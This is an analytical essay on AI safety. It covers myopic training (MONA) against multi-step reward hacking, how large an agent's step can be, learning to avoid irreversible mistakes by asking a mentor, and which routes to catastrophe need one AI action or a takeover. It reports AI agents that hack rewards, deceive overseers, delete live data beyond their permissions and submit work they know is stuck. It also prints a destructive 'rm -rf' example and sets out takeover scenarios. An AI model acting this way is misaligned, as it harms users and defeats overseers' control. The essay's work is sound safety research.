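Developers have adopted step-level rewards for a different reason. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that do long tasks, a single reward at the end of a long run gives little guidance about which steps helped. Researchers have therefore made step-level rewards central to training, and mostly try to get them without human labels for each step. Rewarding each step doesn't by itself make training myopic. The models that hacked the coding and loan tasks also received a reward at every step, and they learned to hack because training added those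 rewards together. Some automatic methods also calculate each step's score from the final result, which MONA rules out.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. That judgement now looks dated. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes reward hacking as growing substantially worse and more sophisticated as developers scaled up training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists MONA among the remedies for agents that deceive their overseers over several steps. Other defences may not cover such cases yet. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, leaves hacking over several turns to future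 work.

### How small does a step have to be?

Farquhar and colleagues found that their coding model sometimes wrote a program that looked up the expected answer to each test. MONA does nothing to prevent single-step hacks like this one, but a penalty for long programs happened to remove the model's incentive to use it.

They therefore add a rule that each step should be safely smaller than any that could have an unacceptably dangerous effect, and no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. Shortening an action usually makes it easier to judge, but may not limit the damage it can do.

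The length of an action in text is a poor guide to the size of its effect, because the text is only an instruction to another system. The effect depends on what that system controls and who else relies on it. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, and the trading agent gave away its whole holding with only three extra digits.

A paragraph is about the largest unit that a person can judge at a glance. A bad paragraph in a draft novel does no harm until somebody publishes it, but a paragraph may be far too large a step when the reader is an expert who lacks one fact about a weapon. Splitting the paragraph into sentences wouldn't help much, because one of them would still contain the fact. The designers would have to consider who is reading in order to follow the rule.

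Shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer, are shorter still. On many systems `rm -rf build/*` empties one folder, while `rm -rf build /*`, with one extra space, deletes everything the user has permission to delete. An overseer could easily miss the space. Nobody can divide the command into safer pieces either, because it does nothing until the whole command runs. The designers can only reduce what the command can reach, as a key with narrower permissions would have done at PocketOS.

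A software release may contain thousands of lines, too many to judge at once. An agent can write the code as a series of small changes that an overseer scores separately, but publishing it is still a single action. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers affected, the update would have reached 85,000, and deciding whether to continue would have been a separate step. Releasing in stages works for software that stays where its makers send it, but a worm can spread from one machine, so even the smallest first stage would be too large.

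A day-long run is many steps in MONA's sense, because the computer responds after every command. A developer could still treat it as one step by scoring only the finished work. Within that day, the agent would then have all the incentives of ordinary training, including the incentive to set up multi-step hacks. Scoring each command instead would take a person more than eight hours if the run contained 500 commands and each took a minute to judge. The time required gives developers a reason to use AI overseers or larger steps. In the discussion under Farquhar and colleagues' post, Shah suggested that if an agent's basic actions are as small as clicking a button, one step might contain around 100 of them.

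According to the post, designers "get to pick the step size such that individual steps have limited impact". This is true of a simulation, where they also decide what each action can do. On a live system, even the smallest available action may have too much impact, in which case the designers have to change the system or keep the agent away from it.

### Does it help that single-step hacks are easier to detect?

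Farquhar and colleagues defend, on practical grounds, a method that leaves single-step hacks in place. They expect these hacks to be easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones, because a single action gives the agent fewer ways to mislead its evaluators. They also expect the hacks to usually result in useless behaviour rather than serious harm. Both claims are plausible for typical hacks. For example, a program that looks up its test answers is useless, and reading the code shows why.

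Whether detection helps depends on when it happens. During training, an agent might delete a simulated database because this clears an error message. The developers can notice the deletion a week later, correct the reward and restart the simulation, and nobody has lost anything.

Now suppose the agent is working on live systems. In a million steps it takes 100 harmful ones, and a monitor spots 99 of them within a minute. If people can undo every harm they spot, only one lasts. If they can't undo any, all 100 last unless the developers fix the agent after the first few. Even when harms can't be undone, early detection helps a lot if each one is small, because noticing one lost folder may let the developers save many others. It helps much less if the first harmful step releases a worm or discloses a dangerous method.

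Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about "patching", which means correcting bad behaviour after noticing it. They write that patching assumes people can act before any high-stakes damage occurs, which they think is reasonable for the systems of early 2025 but perhaps not for future systems in critical roles. Their defence of single-step hacks depends on the same assumption whenever detection comes after the action.

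Their defence is stronger if the overseer judges the step before it takes effect. MONA's approval could be used this way because it is a forecast and doesn't need the outcome, but MONA uses it only as a training score and doesn't hold the action back. For agents that operate computers, Shah would let the overseer see the immediate result of each action before scoring it, which should prevent many simple mistakes. But if the action deletes the only copy of a file, the file is already lost when the overseer sees the result. A reader of the post suggested letting an overseer roll back actions that turn out badly, which helps only where a rollback is possible.

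MONA can still teach an agent some caution, because an overseer can include the value of waiting in its approval and so train the agent to check before it deletes anything. This depends on the overseer recognising the danger during training and on the agent continuing to check afterwards. An agent that checked in 9,999 of every 10,000 cases would still skip the check about ten times in 100,000 deletions.

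## Can a system learn to avoid a mistake it can make only once?

An agent that skips ten checks in 100,000 deletions could presumably improve with more training. But it would ordinarily improve by skipping a check, losing something and getting a lower reward, so the loss has to be one that somebody can tolerate.

Researchers have proved that many methods of learning by trial and error eventually do well, but Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that nearly all of this theory assumes every error is recoverable. Some proofs assume a limit on the harm a single action can do. Others assume that the agent returns to its starting point after each episode, or that it can get from any state to any other. A chess program meets these conditions because it can always start another game, but a self-driving car that has killed somebody can't make up for it by driving well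 afterwards.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes what goes wrong without such an assumption. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent must choose between two actions it has never tried, with no way to tell them apart. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). If the agent picks the wrong one, it learns which was right but can never act on that knowledge. Some measures of learning don't detect this failure because they compare the agent with the best possible performance from its current position. Once the agent is in Hell, all its actions are equally bad, so by these measures it is doing as well as possible.

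### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster at each step. Its chance of avoiding disaster for 1,000 steps is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a system has a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster at each step, given that no disaster has happened so far, its chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one is about 1 in 22,000. This holds even if the steps are not independent.

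For an agent to have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a disaster, the risk per step must be at most about 1 in 100,000. For a million steps, it must be at most about 1 in 100 million. Testing could hardly confirm a risk that low, since 95% confidence would require roughly 300 million steps without a disaster.

These figures assume a constant risk, but a learning agent's risk should fall, and its chance of avoiding disaster depends on how fast. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps, reaching 1% at step 10 and 0.1% at step 100. The agent then has a 47% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a disaster and a 23% chance of getting through a million, and the chance keeps shrinking towards zero. If the risk instead falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps, the agent has about an 84% chance of never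 having a disaster, however long it runs. In both cases the average risk per step approaches zero, which is the kind of improvement guaranteed in ordinary learning theory.

### When no single decision matters much

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described a setting in which learning from errors is good enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions, and only its average behaviour over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than the time developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. When an unfamiliar kind of case comes up, the AI may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become serious. Christiano proposes solving this easier part of the alignment problem first, without claiming that the real world is low-stakes.

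His target is for the AI's total loss, compared with a system that behaves as people want, to be no more than the order of:

ρk√T

T is the number of decisions the AI makes. ρ (rho) is the most one decision can matter, which is the largest difference in expected value between two outputs the AI could give, assuming it behaves well from then on. k is the delay, in decisions, before the AI learns from a decision. If k is 100, developers have trained the AI on everything up to 100 decisions ago. "The order of" allows for a constant multiplier, which the examples here set to 1.

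With ρ = 1, k = 100 and T = 1,000,000, the target is:

1 × 100 × 1,000 = 100,000

If an AI can lose up to 1 on each of a million decisions, it could lose 1,000,000 in total, and the target allows it to lose a tenth of that. Over 100 million decisions, the target allows only 1% of the possible loss. Christiano notes that the mathematics behind the square root does not strictly apply to neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold.

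Now suppose that one of the million decisions can cost everything, all 1,000,000 units. This makes ρ equal to 1,000,000, and the target becomes:

1,000,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 100,000,000,000

The AI may now lose up to 100 billion when there is only 1 million to lose. An AI that destroyed everything with its first decision would meet the target easily. Retraining after every decision (k = 1) would not help, because the allowed loss would still be a thousand times what exists. A longer run would only make the allowed loss larger. Christiano says the bound is meaningful only when ρk, the damage the AI can do before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

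Because k counts decisions, it also grows with the AI's speed. If developers retrain a model once a week and its copies together take 100,000 actions a day, k is 700,000. Minor actions could then add up to a lot of damage before anyone corrects the model.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. An AI could still cause enormous trouble there if people couldn't understand what it was doing. For example, if each of 1,000 decisions removed 0.1% of what remained of something valuable, about 37% would be left. Retraining would prevent this only if somebody recognised the small losses and scored them as losses.

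### Learning from a mentor

For high-stakes decisions, an agent needs some way to learn about an action without trying it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent ask a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI doctor. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a single serious medical error.

At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks. If it asks, it finds out what the mentor would do and does the same. Every action has a payoff, μ (mu), which is the chance of avoiding irreparable harm at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding harm throughout:

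μ₁ × μ₂ × μ₃ × … × μ_T

A single disaster affects a product of payoffs far more than it affects their sum. If 999 payoffs are 1 and one is 0, the average is 0.999 but the product is 0.

The agent never sees these payoffs, because in reality people find out whether harm happened but not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor's answers. Its "regret" is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding harm minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want this regret to approach 0 as runs get longer. They also want the agent to ask the mentor in a shrinking share of steps, so that it eventually works mostly alone.

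This approach assumes that similar situations call for similar actions. If the agent copies the mentor's answer from a situation at distance *d* from its own, its chance of avoiding harm is at most L × *d* lower than if it had asked the mentor, where L is a fixed number. With L at 1 and a distance of 0.001, copying adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk. The distance has to reflect whatever matters for safety. In an example from the 2025 paper, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the distance between the two spots would have to be large.

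Even with this assumption, the first result is negative. For any agent that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps, there are environments where its regret approaches 1, meaning the agent is almost certain to cause harm that the mentor would certainly avoid.

To prove this, Plaut and colleagues place all possible situations on a line and divide it into sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in the next, so it has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked for help.

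Take a million steps, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections, with L at 1. At least 9,000 sections contain no question, so the agent guesses wrongly in about 450,000 steps. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the risks add up:

450,000 ÷ 40,000 = 11.25

The agent's chance of avoiding harm throughout is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. This is a worst case, and real environments may be much less dangerous, but it shows that an agent can be nearly right every time and still be almost certain to cause harm at some point.

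The positive result also requires the mentor's behaviour to follow a fairly simple rule. More exactly, the rule must come from a known set that an ordinary learner could master if errors did little harm. The environment with thousands of unrelated sections does not meet this condition, because each section makes the mentor's rule more complicated.

The agent keeps a collection of candidate rules and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor. At each step it picks a rule, favouring those with more weight, and looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose the action that rule recommends. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights accurate.

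The weights make wrong actions rare, and the similarity check limits the harm each one can do. If the agent takes 100 wrong actions in a million steps, and each adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the risk, together they add at most 0.1%. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the agent's regret and its rate of asking approach 0 as runs get longer. A longer run can be safer, even though extra steps can only add risk, because the designers set the similarity threshold according to the planned length of the run. An agent with a longer planned run asks about smaller differences.

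The guarantee is limited by how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 99.9% chance of avoiding harm at each step, an agent that matches the mentor perfectly has a 37% chance of avoiding harm over 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

### Earning reward, and managing without a mentor

The 2024 result covers only safety. In the 2025 follow-up, Plaut and colleagues extend it to agents that must also earn reward. One action can affect everything that follows in these environments, and nobody resets the agent. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that enters Hell when the mentor would have entered Heaven falls further behind at every step.

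The average shortfall per step and the rate of asking can both provably approach 0. The earlier result helps because the agent never sees the payoffs, so the result's guarantee holds for any harm that fits the assumptions, including missing good states that the mentor would have reached.

However, progress can be extremely slow. Ignoring constant factors, the share of steps in which the agent asks falls as 1/T^(1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

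| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed for the share to fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 thousand |
| 3 | 18% | 100 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10 billion trillion |

A coding agent's situation surely has more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues point out that starting the agent with a set of examples could help a great deal, but they say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

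Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed AI system can have a human supervisor, so they replace the mentor with an option to do nothing. Doing nothing always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives a reward of at most 1 and can lose any amount. They prove that an agent that always acts at its first step, however unfamiliar the case, can have an infinite expected loss. Their cautious agent still learns from tolerable errors, but it acts only in cases fairly close to those it already handles well, and it stops acting in any group of cases where the results are clearly bad.

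If all cases are unfamiliar, this agent cannot safely start acting in any of them. It can never find out whether acting would have been better, because it gets no feedback when it does nothing. The approach also works only where doing nothing is safe.

### Do real agents meet the conditions?

A mentor has to know which actions are safe. At PocketOS, nobody knew that the agent's token could delete live data, so a colleague might well have approved the command. The people at Railway presumably knew, but they weren't supervising the agent.

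Mentors are also less consistent than the theory supposes. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) note that most methods for handing decisions to an expert treat the expert's reliability as fixed, although tiredness and bias change it. Their method adjusts to the expert's recent results, and it outperformed earlier ones on three tasks, including medical diagnosis. It would be harder to use where nobody learns for months whether the expert was right. Experts can also disagree about when an agent needs permission. For *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked three computer science students to judge 156 scenarios in which an agent could act, ask or refuse, and all three agreed on only 79.

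The agent has to recognise that a case is unfamiliar before it can ask about it. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent measures similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which does not exist. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested image classifiers on blurred and noisy pictures. Systems trained to decide when to defer to an expert did poorly, while those that relied on the classifier's own uncertainty did better.

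Language-model agents often fail to notice what they don't know. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled several necessary facts in each. For example, one task requires counting "quick" pit stops without defining quick. The agent could ask a simulated colleague for the missing facts. Four leading models from early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to work out what to ask. The test is hard because an agent has to fill every gap to pass, but a model passed if any of three attempts succeeded, whereas an irreversible action allows only one attempt.

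In AgentAbstain, noticing a problem did not always stop a model from acting. In 45% of one class of Claude Opus 4.6's failures, the model recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

In the theory, the agent always gets the mentor's answer before it acts, but real agents may not wait for one. Pochampally gave ten models 48 scenarios, first asking whether to go ahead with a proposed action, then having the models carry out the same scenarios as tasks with simulated tools. All ten asked the user less often when carrying out the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell the most, from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause of the drop is unclear because the two tests differ in several ways, including that the second never mentions permission. Still, a model that gives cautious answers about hypothetical actions may be much less cautious when it acts.

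The models did take some account of reversibility. When judging a proposed action, they were 17 to 63 percentage points less likely to go ahead if it could not be undone (for example, permanently deleting a file instead of moving it to the trash). Some of the paired scenarios also differed in other ways, so reversibility may not explain the whole difference.

### What a myopic agent needs

The method in the theorems compares the present situation with earlier ones and involves no planning, so a myopic agent could follow it. But the agent would have little reason to adopt it on its own.

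*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives a standard rule for a single decision: the agent should hand it to an expert if the agent's expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. Suppose a mistaken deletion causes a loss of 10,000 and asking causes a loss of 5. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time and the expert is wrong 0.1% of the time, the expected loss is 100 if the agent decides and 15 if it asks (10 from the expert's mistakes plus 5 from asking), so the agent should ask.

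If the damage comes after the current step, an agent with a discount factor of 0 counts only the cost of 5 for asking, so it deletes without asking. It also places no value on reusing the answer in later cases, although the agent in the theorems becomes self-sufficient by reusing answers.

Designers can change this by rewarding the question itself. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model also received a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its performance on programming tasks. This training was not myopic, but a myopic agent would count the reward for each question.

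With those numbers, asking pays whenever a question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant:

0.3 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0

That may be reasonable for a question about pit stops. Before deleting what might be the only copy of a database, an agent should ask even if there is only a 5% chance that something is wrong. The designers would have to increase the reward for asking as the stakes rise, so they would need to judge beforehand which actions have high stakes.

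Developers can train an agent to ask for help in a simulation, where mistakes cause no real harm. But Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations in use, and an agent may not recognise that it should ask for help in one of them.

A written rule can replace some of this judgement. Pochampally gave three models explicit policies on when to ask, which the models followed with 97% to 100% accuracy. All six errors were unnecessary questions. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) instead adds a "quit" action, which the agent can use to end a task it considers too uncertain or risky. The agent still has to decide when to quit, and quitting halfway through a task could itself do harm.

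An outside check that holds certain commands for approval does not depend on the agent's judgement, but the people who write its rules have to anticipate which commands are dangerous. PocketOS's rule about destructive commands did not cover the destructive command the agent ran.

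## What share of the routes to catastrophe needs only one step from the AI?

The value of a rule against particular commands depends partly on what share of the routes to catastrophe run through a single command. Nobody has measured this share. Doing so would require a complete list of routes and a probability for each, and neither exists. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls it intractable to list every possible harm from AI, because there are so many pathways. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps six kinds of catastrophe step by step but gives no probabilities. There are also no past cases to count, because no AI catastrophe has happened.

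Researchers have published many scenarios, though, and most give some idea of what the AI would have to do.

### Ten routes

Published lists sort catastrophes differently. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort them by accountability, according to whether one group created the AI, what effects that group expected and whether it meant harm. Hendrycks and colleagues, as Chin summarises them, use four categories: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates decisive catastrophes, which happen in one abrupt event, from accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse.

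None of these lists includes the number of steps the AI takes. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, but an AI could spend years preparing it. The last two columns of the table are therefore judgements about what each scenario requires.

| Route | What the AI does | Steps by the AI | Where any long-term planning sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by an AI | Gains power and keeps it while people resist | Many | In the AI |
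| Weapon made with AI help | Supplies a missing fact, or coaches somebody through the work | One to several hundred | In people |
| Worm | Releases code that copies itself | One | Nowhere, or in the worm |
| Infrastructure failure | Sends a faulty command or update to widely used systems | One | Nowhere |
| Mistaken advice in a nuclear crisis | Reports an attack that is not happening | One | In people, who prepared the retaliation |
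| Accidental release of dangerous material | Publishes a file that should have stayed private | One | Nowhere |
| Automated military escalation | Retaliates whenever an opponent crosses a set line | Many, each short | Nowhere, though people set the lines |
| Popular but harmful assistant | Gives slightly harmful suggestions to millions of people | Many, each short | Nowhere |
| Accumulated damage and a final trigger | Contributes to many disruptions, perhaps including the last | Many | Nowhere in particular |
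| Gradual loss of human control | Does more and more of the work of companies and governments | Many | Spread among people, companies and AI systems |

Four of the ten routes need only one step from the AI: the worm, the infrastructure failure, the nuclear mistake and the accidental release. The weapon could be a fifth if the person asking is an expert who lacks a single fact. Takeover is the only route that clearly requires the AI itself to have a long-term plan. Similarly, of the six risks in Chin's comparison, only a sudden loss of control has an AI as the sole actor.

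The other four routes take many steps, but no AI has to keep the same aim from one step to the next. Critch and Russell imagine an email assistant that suggests replies and privately explains the reasons for them. The assistant gets positive feedback whenever the user sends its suggestion, which happens more often when the explanation makes the user nervous about offending somebody. Over several years, people become anxious and distrustful. The feedback comes with each message, so even an assistant with a discount factor of 0 could learn to give such explanations. The share of routes that need no long-term planning by the AI is therefore much larger than the share that need only one step.

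In another of their stories, an advice chatbot does well in a six-month trial. More than half of young adults then start using it, and it often tells them to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress. Groups of friends who have received this advice leave their jobs or colleges together. Each answer might have been reasonable for one person, but the harm comes from how many people received it.

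Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative scenario set in 2040, in which AI-generated misinformation has damaged public debate, criminals exploit insecure household devices, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A modest shock, perhaps a single mistake by an AI, could then cause failures that spread from one weakened institution to another. But calling this a one-step pathway would attribute to the mistake damage that mostly came from years of other events.

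People may gradually lose control to AIs that plan extensively but don't plan for that outcome. In Critch and Russell's scenario, companies automate their managers because automated firms trade faster and more cheaply. The firms come to supply one another, until people can't understand what the firms do or live without them. Each firm's software may plan years ahead for profit, but no firm sets out to exhaust the farmland and drinking water that people need.

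*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) implies that the table should contain no single-step routes. It argues that each individual action is harmless under normal conditions, because developers can identify and exclude harmful ones, and that the danger comes from sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions. Osogami would therefore limit how many steps an agent may take on its own. For example, regulators could allow 100 actions if experience shows that every sequence of up to 99 has a very low risk.

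That reasoning works only if any single action is safe. Developers can exclude an action that is harmful everywhere, but they can hardly exclude running commands or sending messages, which are harmful only with certain contents or on certain systems. The PocketOS agent's command, for example, would have done no damage to an unused volume. The phrase "under normal conditions" covers some of these cases, but an agent can't always tell whether conditions are normal. A limit on the number of steps looks more useful against takeover, because a limit of a hundred steps would rule out a plan that needs a million.

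The single-step routes depend heavily on what the AI can reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of an AI's surroundings that affect the risk of losing control of it: how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI can use, and what it has permission to do. These features seem to matter at least as much for single-step routes. A mediocre model with access to a power grid's controls could cause a failure that a far more capable model without access could not.

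### A false warning in a nuclear crisis

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warnings. The warning system had no goals, but plans for retaliation already existed, so it could have helped start a nuclear war with nothing more than a single false report.

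An AI that advises commanders could make a similar mistake in one output by misreading sensor data or expressing too much confidence in weak evidence. It is less clear whether anyone would act on it. Petrov had a reason for doubt that did not come from the satellites, and officers can compare one type of sensor with another. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI's output without enough scrutiny, and a leader with only minutes to decide has little time to scrutinize it.

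In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is useful, but it doesn't prevent a president from basing that decision on an AI's false report.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a war that no one decides to start at the time. Countries hand their defence to fleets of drones programmed to attack immediately if certain "red lines" are crossed. Leaders tighten these rules to look tough in negotiations. A small violation then sets off a counterattack, which crosses one of the other side's red lines and triggers another attack. Leaders who try to loosen the rules look weak to their own voters, and the fighting eventually becomes a global war that kills almost everyone.

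The drones in this story could carry out every step without planning the war or caring about anything beyond the violation they are responding to. The important planning happened earlier, when people decided what the drones should treat as an attack, and those people didn't plan the war either.

### Does a catastrophe need an AI that plans?

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* makes the best-known argument for concentrating on AI systems that plan. He considers systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, research or persuasion. These systems also plan, meaning they use a model of the world to choose actions that serve their objectives. They have what he calls strategic awareness, because their model represents fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people.

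Carlsmith's argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. He gives each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
- It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
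- Some of the systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying these gives his original estimate:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. These are one person's rough judgements, and he describes them as highly unstable.

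Carlsmith gives less weight to AI failures that don't involve seeking power, because people should find them easier to contain. He imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of two towns. The failure may do serious harm, but the AI isn't trying to get more computers or to stop engineers from replacing it, so the power it already has limits the harm it can do. He compares this kind of failure to contamination from a nuclear plant, which is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

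This fits the outages at AWS and CrowdStrike well. Recovery was slow, but nothing was working against it. The argument is weaker for harm that multiplies. In a footnote, Carlsmith accepts that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than contamination is, though they lack the relevant intelligence. An agent that releases a worm needs no lasting power, and engineers who notice the release immediately may still be too late to contain it.

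His definition of planning can also include short-sighted systems. A system can plan for a single action, and one that only answers questions can still count as a planner. He adds that even a short time may be enough for an extremely capable system to do a lot of harm. His argument could therefore still apply to an AI that cares only about the next hour, though he thinks such a short horizon would weaken the AI's reasons to seek power.

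People could also supply the planning and strategic awareness. Suppose a spy service has an AI that is superb at hacking and persuasion but has no aims between requests. Officers choose the targets and decide when to attack and when to hide, while the AI does work that no human team could do. If the officers use it to seize lasting control of a country or the world, it matters little to everyone else that the AI had no goal of gaining power. This danger could arrive sooner than an AI takeover because it requires less of the AI. The Stuxnet worm is an older example of the same division of labour. People spent years planning the attack, and the worm carried it out, reportedly leading to the loss of 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site.

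The example moves the agency from the AI to the spy service, but the two together still have all three of Carlsmith's properties. It therefore seems to support his argument about what a takeover requires more than it challenges it. Where the planning happens still matters for prevention. Investigators can follow people who have to recruit help, move money and talk to one another, but they would have to test or inspect an AI to detect its hidden aim. One person can also direct only so many systems at once, which may limit how fast such a plan can grow. Myopic training affects only the AI, so it does nothing about the officers' ambitions.

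The spy service's officers, however, would call on the AI thousands of times, so the example is not a one-step pathway. It shows that an AI can contribute to a takeover without long-term goals of its own, but a single answer or command would rarely be enough.

### What surveys of experts can tell us

A survey could in principle replace a count of scenarios with probabilities. In August 2020, Clarke, apc and Schuett sent one to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). It asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category.

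The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Individual researchers often favoured particular scenarios, but they favoured different ones, so the five medians were close together.

In two of the five scenarios, war and deliberate misuse, people take the actions that directly cause the catastrophe. The medians for these two add up to between 20% and 25%. All six medians add up to less than 100%, as medians can, so the two scenarios account for about 26% to 33% of that total. This is a rough measure of the weight the group put on routes where people do the planning.

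It is much less informative about single steps. A war or an attack could involve AI at every stage, and the "other" category could include accidents that need only one bad command. The scenarios also overlap, since somebody could misuse AI during a war. The researchers answered before ChatGPT existed, when few of them could have used an AI agent able to delete a database.

Later surveys have been larger but less specific. AI Impacts, a research group, reports that the median machine learning researcher in one of its surveys appeared to put the chance of human extinction from human-level AI at 5% to 10%, depending on the question. That figure doesn't separate takeovers from accidents, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the risk needs only one step from the AI.

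### Counting scenarios or adding up probabilities

Four routes out of ten is 40%, but that share depends on how finely the list is divided. If the table split takeover into five separate routes, the same four would be 4 of 14, or 29%, even though the danger would be the same.

Probabilities can give a very different answer. Suppose that takeover has a 5% chance of happening, each of the four single-step routes has a 0.1% chance, and each of the other five has a 0.5% chance. Suppose also that no two of them happen together. The total is 7.9%, and the single-step share is:

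0.4 ÷ 7.9 ≈ 5%

These numbers are invented. Someone who thinks takeover is nearly impossible could keep the other figures and get a share of about 14%.

The share also depends on which list of routes is used. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) covers only cases where an AI far more capable than people gains a decisive advantage and uses it, so a count based on that model would include no single-step routes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts gradual, permanent loss of human power in a separate branch from other catastrophes. Removing that route from the table would raise the single-step share from 40% to 44%.

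The sheer number of actions is a reason to give single steps more weight. A takeover may require a rare combination of ability, motive and opportunity, whereas agents take irreversible actions every minute. If agents took a trillion actions a year and 0.8% were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, there would be 8 billion irreversible actions. Suppose that one in 100 billion of these started a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would then be:

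1 − e^(−0.08) ≈ 0.08

If the rate were one in 100 trillion instead, the chance would be less than 0.01%. No realistic test could distinguish these two rates, so people can reasonably disagree about whether single steps are a small or large part of the risk.

### How much harm counts as a catastrophe?

Laws and company policies set very different thresholds, and they also differ in how they treat harm that is sudden or permanent.

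| Text | Amount of harm | Sudden or irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident | No separate test |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Significant impact, with no fixed number | Speed, cascading effects and difficulty of reversal all help to identify a serious risk |
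| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | One criterion for close tracking is that the harm is instantaneous or cannot be remedied |

SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Its threshold for harm is low enough to include many one-step pathways. But its definition of catastrophic risk covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or commits, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. An agent that shut down a hospital network by mistake could therefore kill more than 50 people and apparently still fall outside the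 definition.

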